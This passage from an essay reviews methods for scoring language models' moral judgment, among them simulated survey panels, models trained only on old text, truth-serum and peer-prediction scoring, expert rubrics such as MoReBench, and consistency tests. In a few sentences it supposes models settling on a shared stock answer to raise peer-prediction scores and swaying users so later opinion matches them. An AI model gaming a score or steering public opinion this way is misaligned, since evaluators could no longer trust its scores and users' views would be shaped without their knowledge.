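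The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 overall and 0.80 on the 12 questions that were new or had new answer scales. But the distribution of its answers differed significantly from the real one on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85 percent of simulated residents walked "a few times a week", compared with 16 percent of real ones. The model also overestimated residents' knowledge, predicting that 4 percent would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, when the real figure was 56 percent.

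A model can rank disputes correctly and still predict the percentages badly. Suppose it predicts that 90, 85 and 80 percent of a panel will condemn three schemes, and the real figures are 70, 50 and 30 percent. The ranking is perfect, but the last prediction is off by 50 percentage points. Evaluators could still use such a model if they only want to know which disputes will draw the most condemnation. If they want to score predictions of a panel's split, they need to measure how far the predicted percentages are from the real ones.

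Bafna and colleagues asked mostly about everyday local matters such as open windows and nearby shops, so their results may not carry over to moral disputes, but their procedure does. The study also shows why evaluators should store every raw answer. The registered predictions gave a correlation of 0.62, but a coding error had dropped valid answers to four questions. The researchers used the stored responses to recompute the correlation and reported both figures.

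The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reached a more negative conclusion about "digital twins", simulated versions of survey respondents. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that they estimate public opinion poorly, especially for Republicans and Black adults. According to a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), they tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Both errors would matter in a moral test, since the twins could make a panel of mostly uncertain people look polarised.

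### The verdict of later generations

A poll next year may repeat this year's prejudices. A more ambitious substitute for a known answer is the opinion that people will hold in fifty or a hundred years. Evaluators could seal a model's verdicts now and leave the comparison to their successors, but the results would come too late to help anyone choose between today's models. The alternative is a backtest, in which evaluators take a model trained only on text from before some past date and compare its verdicts with the opinions people came to hold later.

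Suppose a model trained on text up to 1914 judges 30 disputes that arose later. It agrees with today's prevailing view on 21 of them, whereas most commentators at the time held that view on only 15. The difference, six disputes, measures how far the model anticipated changes in opinion. The evaluators need to include disputes on which opinion stayed the same, because if opinion had reversed on all 30, a model that always contradicted the majority at the time would score 30 out of 30.

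#### Models trained only on old text

In a talk called *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposes training models only on material from before a chosen date, such as 2019, 1900 or even 200 AD. He wants to use them to test methods of forecasting and scientific invention, and to let people talk with something like a person from 1700. Researchers could also score the models' moral verdicts against later opinion.

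Later information could still leak in, for example through a modern editor's notes. Evans adds that what people keep depends on what they care about, which leaves "a shadow of the future on past data". This selection is a particular problem for moral questions. Because the abolitionists' view prevailed, libraries may have preserved and digitised their writings more carefully than those of their forgotten opponents. A model trained on the surviving text could then seem to foresee the shift towards abolition because abolitionist writings are over-represented in that text.

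The other obstacles are cost and the shortage of text. Evans estimates that a leading model might need 50 trillion words and more than $200 million. A developer with a small archive could train a weak model on clean text from before 1900, have it paraphrase that text, and train a better model on both the originals and the paraphrases. A modern model could write better paraphrases but might introduce modern ideas. A developer could save money by training one model on text in chronological order and keeping a copy at each date of interest.

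Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1914 doesn't work well, though it would be much cheaper than training a model on period texts. They gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905 to 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. A program trained to date prose placed the continuations mostly in the twenty-first century. Supplying 20 examples instead of one didn't help. The researchers also trained a small model, GPT-1914, only on books from 1880 to 1914, and the program dated its output almost exactly as it dated the real passages.

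Further training on old text is a compromise. After GPT-4o-mini was trained on about 2,000 pairs of period passages, its continuations also fooled the dating program, but people were harder to fool. For a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on about 200 passages covering topics that people understood differently a century ago, such as the cause of the disease beriberi. Expert readers then saw four answers to a question and had to pick the one from a real period source.

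| Source of the answer | Share of readers' choices |
|---|---|
| Real prose, 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini with further training | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

The further training made a large difference, but readers still picked the real text nearly twice as often. The experiment tested style and outlook together, so it doesn't measure how far modern moral views survived the training. Even the experts found attitudes hard to judge. They struggled, for example, to decide how ethnocentric a passage had to be to sound right for 1914. GPT-4o is old, and a current model would probably imitate the period better, but the backtest still wouldn't be valid because the model would have trained on a century of later argument. GPT-1914 avoids that problem, but its writing is much less coherent, and an incoherent answer about a moral dispute reveals little about judgment.

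#### ProgressGym

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym* to test whether methods for training AI can keep up with changing values. They worry about value lock-in, in which AI systems absorb the moral mistakes of their time and entrench them by influencing users. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and made a large and a small model for each of nine centuries, to stand in for people of that time. A questionnaire turns each model's moral views into 19 numbers, and the test compares two models by how similar their numbers are.

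In the part called PG-Predict, a training method is given the preferences of a stand-in for each century in turn and has to produce a model whose values are close to those of later centuries. The best method scored 31.7 out of 45. It updated the model to each century's preferences as they came, without predicting anything. Methods that extended past trends scored at most 31.3.

The result is weak evidence about foresight. The stand-ins are versions of Llama 3 trained further on old text, so even the one for the thirteenth century started from modern material. Qiu and colleagues concede that the stand-ins can reflect historical changes in values only to a limited extent. On some groups of questions, the stand-ins for all nine centuries gave similar results. The researchers suggest that basic morality has been stable, but the shared modern starting point could produce the same pattern. If the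 stand-ins hardly differ between centuries, a method can score well without anticipating any change.

ProgressGym is also poorly suited to new controversies. Its questionnaire leaves out anything that requires knowledge of a particular time, such as a recent event or invention. Extending a trend works only for questions that people were already asking, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new concepts seem to have driven much of past moral progress. For example, nobody could have extrapolated a view on declaring ventilator patients dead, because there were no earlier answers to that question.

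#### Is later opinion better?

Even with a perfect model trained only on old text, the score would measure agreement with later opinion. Treating it as a measure of good judgment requires an argument with three premises.

1. On disputes that now seem settled, such as slavery and judicial torture, later opinion was better than earlier opinion.
2. It became better through a process that tends to correct mistakes, in which people learn relevant facts, hear from those affected and notice inconsistencies.
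3. The same process will operate on the disputes that divide people now.

If all three are true, then where later opinion differs from present opinion, later opinion is more likely to be right, and a model that anticipates it deserves credit.

The usual objection to the first premise is that it is circular. People judge the past by their own standards, so any generation will see history moving towards its own views. This objection has some force, but some of the evidence doesn't depend on present values. For example, defenders of slavery relied on false factual claims about the people they enslaved.

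The second premise is harder to defend in general. Opinion also changes because of conquest, propaganda, new wealth, or the deaths of people who held the old view, all of which can happen without anyone finding a mistake. For some changes, historians can show which arguments persuaded people, and evaluators who use later opinion as a standard should probably limit themselves to those.

Eugenics is a counterexample to the third premise, at least over a few decades. In 1907 Indiana passed the first American law for the compulsory sterilisation of people whom officials considered unfit. Many other states followed, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927. A model trained on text up to 1900 would gain points for endorsing forced sterilisation if it were scored against educated opinion of the 1920s, but lose points if it were scored against today's opinion. Evaluators choose the date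 of the comparison, and they have no rule for deciding which date is late enough.

AI systems could also undermine the third premise in the future. If hundreds of millions of people ask models about moral questions, later opinion will partly reflect the models' answers. A model could then score well because it had persuaded people. One part of ProgressGym simulates this influence by training the stand-ins for people on the tested model's answers.

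Later opinion is better evidence than a panel's first reaction when a long time has passed and historians can identify why opinion changed. New controversies can't yet meet either condition.

### The Bayesian truth serum

All the substitutes so far compare the model with something outside the group of respondents being scored. Other methods use only what the respondents themselves say. The psychologist Dražen Prelec introduced the best known of these, the Bayesian truth serum, in *Science* in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method gives high scores to answers that are more common than people predicted.

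For a respondent who gives answer k, the score is

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares respondents predicted for it. The respondent's own prediction for each answer j is yⱼ, and α is a positive weight. The first part scores the answer. The second scores the prediction and is zero if the prediction is perfect and negative otherwise.

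Suppose 40 percent of the panel call the insurer's scheme wrong, but everyone predicted 25 percent. Each person who said "wrong" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = ln 1.6, or about 0.47. Each person who said "acceptable" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. If α is 1, everyone also loses about 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction.

#### Why candour pays

The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone starts by believing that either 40 or 80 percent of people privately consider the scheme wrong, and that the two are equally likely. Someone who considers it wrong has some evidence for the higher figure, and will expect 67 percent to agree on average. Someone who considers it acceptable will expect only 50 percent to call it wrong. People who hold an opinion therefore expect it to be more common than others do, and so expect the share who hold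 it to be higher than the average prediction.

If everyone else is honest, the expected scores for the answer alone are as follows.

| Private opinion | Says "wrong" | Says "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.05 | −0.28 |
| Acceptable | −0.19 | 0.11 |

Both kinds of people do best by giving their real opinion. Prelec proved that this holds in general if there are many respondents, they start from the same beliefs about how opinion might be distributed, and people with different opinions draw different conclusions about what others think. The proof also assumes that everyone else answers honestly.

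A high score does not make an answer correct, because the scoring rewards people for saying what they think, whether or not they are right. The formula uses only the shares and the predictions, so the subject of the question does not affect the scores. If 40 percent of a panel approved of flogging children and everyone had predicted 25 percent, those who approved would earn the same 0.47.

A later method by Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy is designed to find the correct answer by choosing the one that is more popular than people predicted. If researchers ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect most others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but also expect many others to say yes. The method therefore picks "no", because it is more common than predicted, even if most people say yes.

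The method works for such questions because people with the right answer also tend to know why others get it wrong. That may sometimes be true of moral questions. But a moral opinion can also be surprisingly popular because people are embarrassed to express it, so everyone underestimates how many others share it. In the insurer example, the result would show that more people disapprove of the scheme than expected, but not that their disapproval is justified.

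### Scoring people against their peers

Related methods differ mainly in whose answers they use as the reference. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, a respondent gives only an answer. The organisers use it to forecast another respondent's answer, then score the forecast against the other respondent's actual answer.

In the example with the two possible levels of disapproval, an answer of "wrong" implies a 67 percent chance that a random peer will also say "wrong". If the peer does, the respondent's Brier score is 0.11, and otherwise it is 0.44. Someone who thinks the scheme is wrong expects an average score of 0.22 for saying so and 0.25 for saying "acceptable", so honesty is slightly better. But the basic method rewards honesty only as long as respondents don't settle on a common answer, because if they all agree to say "wrong" whatever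 they think, each gets a better score of 0.11.

Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock developed reciprocal scoring for questions that never resolve, such as what would have happened under a different policy. Two separate groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question, and each person's score depends on how close they come to the other group's median. Someone who has no particular information about the other group does best by thinking carefully about the question, because the others are presumably doing so too. On questions that did resolve, the researchers found that reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did.

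For moral questions, the method can penalise members who have unusual but good reasons. Suppose members estimate the probability that the insurer's scheme is wrong, and the other group's median is 70 percent. A member who says 62 percent gets a squared error of 0.0064, while one who has found a strong defence of the scheme and says 20 percent gets 0.25. A member who expects the others to miss the defence would score better by answering as if they had missed it too.

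Self-resolving prediction markets, which Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen proposed in 2023, score participants against a better-informed reference. Participants state a probability one after another, each seeing all the earlier reports, and after each report there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The organisers then pay most participants according to how close they came to the final report, which stands in for the outcome because the last participant has seen the most information. This requires later participants to have learned something real from earlier ones. If the first few people have all read the same opinion column, the final report may mostly reflect that column.

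### Using these methods on language models

If models scored one another in this way, evaluators could question a dozen of them about a new dispute on the day it began, without recruiting anyone. But the methods assume that respondents contribute separate information, and models trained on much of the same text may not.

If nine models answer and the correlation between any two models' answers is 0.8, the formula used earlier for several items about one dispute gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.8), so the nine provide about as much information as 1.2 independent respondents. Each model may predict the others' answers well because they all learned the same habits, even if none of them weighed the facts of the dispute.

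Shared habits also make it easier to settle on a common answer. If every model tends to answer that a new technology "raises serious concerns", their answers will match without any plan. In the peer prediction example, they would get 0.11 instead of the 0.22 that honest respondents expect. A model that answered differently because it took account of a good safeguard in the briefing would get a worse score.

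These methods encourage people to answer honestly by rewarding high scores, but that incentive doesn't apply to a frozen model answering a single prompt. A developer could train a model to maximise the score, but the training would reinforce whatever raised it, including agreement with other models on a stock answer.

Using people as the model's peers avoids most of the problem of shared training data, but the evaluators are then scoring the model on how well it predicts a panel again. The truth serum seems more useful for the panel itself. Asking members to predict one another's answers takes little extra effort, and a large gap between the predictions and the real split would show that people misjudge how common their own view is.

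## Scoring reasons and consistency

Two models can both call the insurer's listening scheme wrong, one because customers who refuse may end up paying more and the other because it condemns almost any new technology. If only verdicts are scored, both models get the same score. To tell them apart, evaluators have to score the reasons each model gives or check whether its verdicts on related cases are consistent.

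### How MoReBench marks an answer

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to score moral reasons. It has 1,000 scenarios, each with a rubric of weighted criteria for scoring a written answer. Fifty-three experts with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the 23,018 criteria. For each scenario, one expert listed at least 20 things a good answer should do or avoid. Experts were instructed to choose criteria that most good answers would meet, whichever side they took. The expert then weighted each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and a second expert edited the list.

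A language model acts as the judge. It reads an answer alongside one criterion at a time and replies yes or no. An answer satisfies a criterion with a positive weight by meeting it, and one with a negative weight by avoiding it. As the researchers describe it, the score is the satisfied share of the total weight:

score = Σ |wⱼ|sⱼ / Σ |wⱼ|.

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and sⱼ is 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if not.

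In one scenario, a climbing team in the Himalayas has a last chance to collect medical data, but Alex, its most reliable climber, shows signs of altitude sickness. The rubric has 20 criteria with a total weight of 51. Recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague, Maya, has a weight of −3. An answer that recommended this but met every other criterion would score 48/51, or 94 percent. Failing to mention that Maya seems to want to continue would lose just as many points. A blank page would score 12 percent because it would avoid both of the harmful responses that the rubric penalizes. A moral test could instead fail any answer that contains one of the worst errors, however many other points it makes.

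To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts mark answers to 100 scenarios and compared several models' marks with one expert's. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the lowest score across five groups of answers was 77.5 for GPT-5 and 76.3 for the much smaller GPT-oss-120b, so typical agreement was somewhat better. The researchers chose GPT-oss-120b because it cost $1.91 for the job, compared with $156 for GPT-5.

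### What the original scores measured

Chiu and colleagues mainly scored thinking traces, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. The table gives the average share of criteria that 14 models satisfied.

| What the criteria cover | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
| Clear reasoning | 53.6% |
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% |
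| Helping the user to act | 50.1% |
| Weighing considerations against one another | 47.9% |

The paper's text gives the last figure as 41.5 percent, but the results for the individual models average 47.9 percent. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) conclude that models have learned to avoid harm but remain "fundamentally undertrained" in moral deliberation. They wrote their summary, *MoReBench*, for Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark.

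Part of the problem may be that companies such as Google and OpenAI tend to publish only a generated summary of a model's reasoning trace, which can leave out the step that a criterion requires. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied only 26.9 percent of the criteria on weighing considerations when the judge read its trace. But when Zhu and Lazar (2026) scored final answers in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, the same model ranked first of 13, with an overall score of 75.1 percent.

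A good score is also hard to identify. In a check on 30 scenarios, experts wrote answers of low, medium and high quality, and the rubric scores distinguished the three levels. The high-quality answers averaged 0.53. A second group of experts argued for the opposite conclusions and averaged 0.55, so the rubrics don't seem to favour one side. The scale used for these figures is unclear from the paper. If it runs from 0 to 1, trained philosophers scored lower than most current models do. If it runs from −1 to 1, as the published formula suggests, the figures correspond to about 77 percent, slightly above the best model.

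### The reanalysis

Zhu and Lazar object that the experts and the models had different tasks. The experts listed everything a good answer might contain, while each model wrote a single answer, which has to leave things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the experts' instructions and had them write rubrics for 100 of the scenarios. The judge then checked whether the moral point of each expert criterion appeared anywhere in the model's rubric.

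| Model | Its answers, marked by the experts' rubrics | Share of the experts' rubrics that its own rubrics covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |

The results for the two small models at the bottom of the table suggest that the task is easy. Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and is far weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 at almost everything, yet its rubrics covered nearly as much. A long rubric is more likely to include any given point, and in another sample of 100 scenarios GPT-5.4 averaged 36 criteria per scenario, compared with the experts' 23. The judge's question was also looser than before, since a rubric only had to express the same underlying point.

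In a second experiment, Zhu and Lazar looked for faults in the experts' rubrics. Many criteria required one particular line of argument, which the instructions had forbidden. One of them, for example, asked an answer to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. GPT-5.4 flagged and rewrote criteria of this kind, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Together they replaced 44 percent of the 11,450 public criteria. The average score of 13 models' answers then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent. (This figure measures answers, so it is unrelated to the 89.0 percent for Claude's rubrics.)

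The two models that rewrote the rubrics were also among the 13 tested, but their scores rose by 19.6 and 17.3 points, in line with the average of 18.4, so there is no sign that they favoured themselves. The bigger concern is that the new criteria are vaguer. An answer now meets the criterion about precedent if it addresses the significance of the therapist's recommendation while also considering the user's reasons for hesitating, which almost any sensible answer does. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 percent, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9 percent.

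Neither the original scores of 60 to 75 percent nor the new ones show how well models reason about moral questions. Much of the original shortfall came from how the experts worded their criteria, and the revised test barely separates strong models from weak ones. Lazar goes further than the evidence in concluding that reasoning about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". The paper itself says that rubrics of this kind can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it.

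Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that appeared in only the models' or only the experts' rubrics, on 100 scenarios chosen to favour the experts. The models had 2.26 times as many, but 45 percent of their extra points concerned framing and practical advice, such as offering actionable steps. Such points would fit almost any dilemma, which matters especially for new disputes. Only 15 percent of the models' extra points concerned consequences, compared with 36 percent of the experts'.

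In one scenario, a music journalist must decide whether to write an anniversary feature about a band whose singer faces credible allegations. GPT-5.4's rubric included consulting an editor and the fact that the investigation was ongoing. The experts pointed out that someone else would probably write the feature anyway and that the other band members might be blameless. The experts' points come from thinking through the particular case, and a test on new disputes should reward such points most.

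### Writing a rubric for a new dispute

A rubric for the insurer's scheme might include these criteria.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Considers that customers who refuse may end up paying more | +3 |
| Considers visitors and children, who have not agreed to anything | +3 |
| Considers that early signs of illness could save lives | +2 |
| Treats acceptance of the discount as proof of free consent | −2 |

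An answer can satisfy all four criteria whether it approves of the scheme or condemns it. Each criterion refers to something in the briefing, so a general essay on privacy would score poorly.

The rubric writers' own views will affect which considerations they list. Two experts who disagree about the dispute could draft separate rubrics and merge them, and someone the scheme affects could add what both missed. A language model can help with the first draft, and Zhu and Lazar recommend having models write rubrics under human supervision. The drafting model should come from a different developer than the models under test, because a model that overlooks a consideration may also leave it out of the rubric.

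The evaluators should lock the rubric before they see any model's answer and before its writers read commentary on the dispute. If the writers have already read the commentary, the model that best repeats it will score highest. But a rubric written in the first week will omit considerations that take time to emerge. Writers who worked on the Character.AI dispute in mid-October 2026 might not have thought of the models already trained on users' chats, and an answer that raised this issue would have received no credit for it.

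To deal with this, evaluators can write a second rubric after a month, listing the new considerations that have appeared in public, and mark the stored answers again. A model without search, whose answer was locked on the first day, can't have copied a point that nobody had yet published about the dispute. Anticipating such points is the closest this kind of test comes to a correct forecast. Evaluators would have to limit each answer to, say, five considerations, because a model that listed 50 could match some by luck. They should report the second score separately, since some of the later considerations will be bad ones that happened to become popular.

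### Preference tests and the effect of style

Evaluators can avoid writing rubrics by showing people two answers and asking which is better. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) did this on a larger scale than Terwiesch and Meincke, asking 900 Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from Appiah on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist". The raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

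Most of those dilemmas were probably not strictly new to the model. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the researchers released a first version of their results soon afterwards, so nearly all 50 columns must predate the model's release. Some may well predate its stated cutoff of October 2023 too, because at the rate of Terwiesch and Meincke's sample, 20 dilemmas in four months, only about 35 would have appeared between the cutoff and the release.

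Style is the more general problem. *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. Length affected the votes far more than headings, lists or bold type did, and some models ranked lower after an adjustment for style. An answer can be longer because it covers more, so a preference for length isn't always a mistake. Still, people who chose GPT-4o over Appiah may have been responding to thoroughness or tone.

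Judge models can also score longer answers higher. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had a judge model compare a GPT-4 model's answers with that same model's standard answers. The model won 22.9 percent of the comparisons when told to be brief and 64.3 percent when told to be wordy.

Longer answers also tend to score higher on rubrics, because they have more chances to satisfy a criterion. Chiu and colleagues therefore publish a second score, which multiplies the first by 1,000 and divides it by the average number of characters. This correction is severe. A model that scores 60 with an average of 3,000 characters gets 20, while one that scores only 15 with an average of 500 gets 30. Setting the same word limit for all models and human writers seems simpler. Evaluators could also have an editor rewrite all the answers in the same style, then check that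 raters can no longer tell which ones came from a model.

### Consistency tests

A consistency test compares a model's answers with one another, so it needs no rubric or panel. Lazar distinguishes three properties. Consistency, in the narrow sense, means giving the same answer to the same question. Robustness means giving the same answer after a change that makes no moral difference. Coherence means giving answers that make sense together across cases that differ in morally relevant ways.

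#### Swapping the parties

In a swap test, evaluators exchange the two sides of a dispute and change nothing else. If a model criticises a Democratic governor for reading employees' messages, it should criticise a Republican governor for doing the same. For a private quarrel, evaluators can present the story from each side's point of view. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which models supported conflicting sides, depending on the framing, in nearly half of the cases.

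Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested several such changes with nine models on 24 political disputes. They reworded the questions, reversed them, added arguments for one or both sides, and translated them into the languages of the countries involved. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and dispute, or 55 percent, the model's position never changed. Grok-3-mini changed its position on five disputes and Mistral 7B on 19. Translation had the largest effect, and models tended to favour the side whose language the question was in.

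Some of these reversals weren't real opposites. Asking whether Russia was justified in attacking Ukraine and then whether it was unjustified is a proper test, because nobody can consistently say yes to both. But the researchers also asked whether Palestinians are entitled to their land and then whether Israelis are entitled to theirs, and many people would say yes to both without contradicting themselves. Swapping the parties can also fail as a test if their roles differ. A landlord and a tenant have different duties, so a model may have good reason to judge them differently for the same act. Before running a swap, evaluators should ask people on both sides of the dispute whether the change ought to matter.

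#### Rewording and irrelevant detail

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reworded the posts and also varied how it asked for a verdict. The table gives average results for both kinds of change, for four models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Change | Verdicts that changed | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| None (asking again) | 8.3% | Full set |
| A sentence removed, or a trivial detail added or altered | 7.5% | Full set |
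| A short addition meant to sway the model | 10.8% | Full set |
| A different point of view, without the forum's jargon | 24.3% | Full set |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% | 100 posts |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% | 100 posts |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% | 100 posts |

Irrelevant details such as the weather had no effect beyond chance, unlike the emotional passages that Shaw and colleagues inserted.

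The last three rows cover changes to the prompt alone, and the paper concludes that such changes matter more than anything in the story. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the smaller sample contained a larger share of the verdicts that change easily. Its 100 posts came in equal numbers from four types of verdict, while more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed only the other party, and those were by far the most stable. The 55 percent also includes errors by the model that sorted the free-form replies into verdicts, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66 percent of the time.

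Removing the instructions still had a large effect. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 percent of cases when they had to choose a verdict. When they saw only the story, they did so in 9.2 percent and mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. People who describe a quarrel to a chatbot rarely supply a list of verdicts, so a test that does may make models seem much stricter than they are in ordinary use. Evaluators should present each dispute both with and without the instructions.

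Four reasoning models still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the prompt changed, even though they work through a question before answering.

Evaluators should measure how often verdicts change when they ask the same question again, and subtract that rate from the rate for altered versions. For the change in point of view, that leaves about 16 of the 24 points. They should also give the altered versions to people. If people also judge the narrator differently when the story is in the third person, the models may be responding to a real effect of who tells the story.

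### A test with graded choices

Coherence is harder to test than robustness, because evaluators have to know how a verdict should change. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested coherence with ladders of seven statements, each describing a slightly better state of the world than the one before. If a model prefers step 4 to an unrelated statement, it should also prefer step 5 to that statement. They started with 146 ladders and kept the 100 whose order another model reliably confirmed.

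They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, and reversed the order of the two options half the time. For one ladder and one fixed statement, this gives seven win rates, p₁ to p₇. The set passes if

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇,

so a single reversal anywhere makes it fail. The score is the share of a model's 3,000 sets that pass, and higher is better. Lazar's article describes it the other way round, as the percentage of violations, but the published results fit the paper's definition.

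Scores ranged from 10.1 percent for a model trained only to predict text to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. When the models compared the steps of a ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time. They could therefore identify the order, but they didn't keep to it when an outside statement was introduced.

Larger models didn't consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 percent without reasoning and 58.6 percent with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1 and 74.3 percent. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

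The first of the score's two weaknesses is that it counts small random variations as failures. Suppose a model's true probability of choosing the ladder statement rises evenly from 20 to 80 percent over the seven steps. If the 20 trials were independent, each pair of neighbouring steps would have about a one in five chance of appearing in the wrong order, so this coherent model would usually fail. The researchers limited the problem by setting the models' sampling randomness to zero.

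The opposite weakness seems more serious. A model that always chose the outside statement would have seven win rates of zero and would pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average win rates were unusually flat, and with reasoning on they showed a reliable upward trend in only 58 percent of sets. The smallest GPT-5.4 model, with reasoning off, scored 25.3 percent and showed a trend in 86 percent of sets. Some of Claude's lead may come from failing to distinguish between steps. Evaluators could fix this by counting only the sets in which the win rate clearly rises between the first step and the last.

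#### Does coherence fall on unfamiliar material?

The results also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models averaged 89 percent on statements about life and species, 43 percent on religion and 39 percent on personal freedom. These differences led Lazar to hypothesize that a model's trained character weakens on unfamiliar material. If so, models should do especially badly on new controversies.

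The evidence for this is thin. The figure for religion comes from one ladder, personal freedom from three, and life and species from four. The paper also offers a different explanation, that people disagree about religion and freedom and models reproduce the disagreement in their training data. Even a thoroughly familiar subject, such as abortion, can be contested.

New disputes could help distinguish between the two explanations. Evaluators could write a series of versions of the insurer's scheme, ranging from deleting every recording within a minute to keeping it for a year, and a matching series for a familiar practice such as employers reading staff email. They would choose pairs in which both practices divide a panel to the same degree. If models were less coherent on the new practice in most pairs, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation.

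### Consistent and wrong

A judge can pass all these tests by being consistent and still be mistaken. A model that called everything wrong would pass every test of swapping and rewording. In a less artificial example from Alali and colleagues, DeepSeek's model sided with the Chinese government in all three wordings of a question about whether China is violating human rights in Xinjiang, while the other eight models took the opposite side in all three. All nine models were consistent, so consistency doesn't help decide which of them to believe.

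The objection is correct, but it applies only when a model passes the consistency test. If each dispute has one right verdict, a model that gives different verdicts on two versions that differ only in irrelevant details must be wrong on at least one of them. A model that changes its verdict on a fraction f of disputes is therefore wrong in at least f/2 of its answers. Changing the point of view changed 24.3 percent of verdicts, which implies an error rate of at least about 12 percent. This bound can be calculated without an answer key. When two verdicts are both reasonable, switching between them shows only that the model has no settled view.

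This gives a minimum for the error rate but no maximum. Evaluators can catch more errors by including changes that ought to matter, as Schröder and colleagues did when they changed a few letters in a scenario to alter its meaning. A model that condemns every version of the insurer's scheme would fail if one version let customers switch the microphone off and pay the same premium. But someone with a thoroughly worked-out bad principle, such as that poor people's privacy doesn't count, would respond consistently to every change and pass that test too.

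Many philosophers think that coherence can do more than this. On a view associated with John Rawls, people improve their moral beliefs by adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Someone who did this carefully might notice that the principle about poor people conflicts with their other beliefs. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog points out that such reflection may make beliefs consistent while leaving a wrong starting point in place. Consistency tests therefore work best alongside a rubric, so that an answer can lose marks for ignoring the people a scheme affects even if its reasoning is consistent.

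### Trusting methods that work elsewhere

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way to get outside evidence about how well a system reasons, even on questions nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog, who describes the plan, calls it arguably the most promising one for AI philosophy. Developers would train several highly capable systems to follow different rules of reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases and another to general principles, or one might favor simple theories and another a close fit to the data. The developers would then see which system does best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and trust that system's answers on moral questions.

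The plan is meant for superintelligent systems, but evaluators could try a small version now. They could give one frozen model ten different sets of reasoning instructions, enter it in a forecasting tournament once with each set, and then use the winning set on new moral disputes.

Skill at forecasting may be evidence of good moral judgment, because checking the facts, considering the other side and noticing one's own contradictions should help with both. People already reason this way when they give more weight to the moral opinion of someone whose judgment has proved sound in other matters.

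The best method for checkable questions may be the wrong one for ethics. A good forecaster often starts from how frequently similar things have happened and gives considerable weight to other people's estimates. Someone who approaches a moral question the same way starts from prevailing opinion, including its mistakes.

Bentham's Bulldog raises a deeper difficulty, that reasoning well may not be enough in ethics without the right starting intuitions. Suppose two systems agree on every fact about the insurer's scheme, including how many illnesses it would detect and how many people would feel watched, but one cares mainly about health and the other mainly about privacy. They would make identical forecasts and solve the same equations, so their scores would tie and give no basis for choosing between them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that many bad intuitions come from known biases, such as failing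 to grasp large numbers, which a superintelligent system would presumably lack. That seems plausible for some moral errors, but putting health before privacy isn't obviously a bias.

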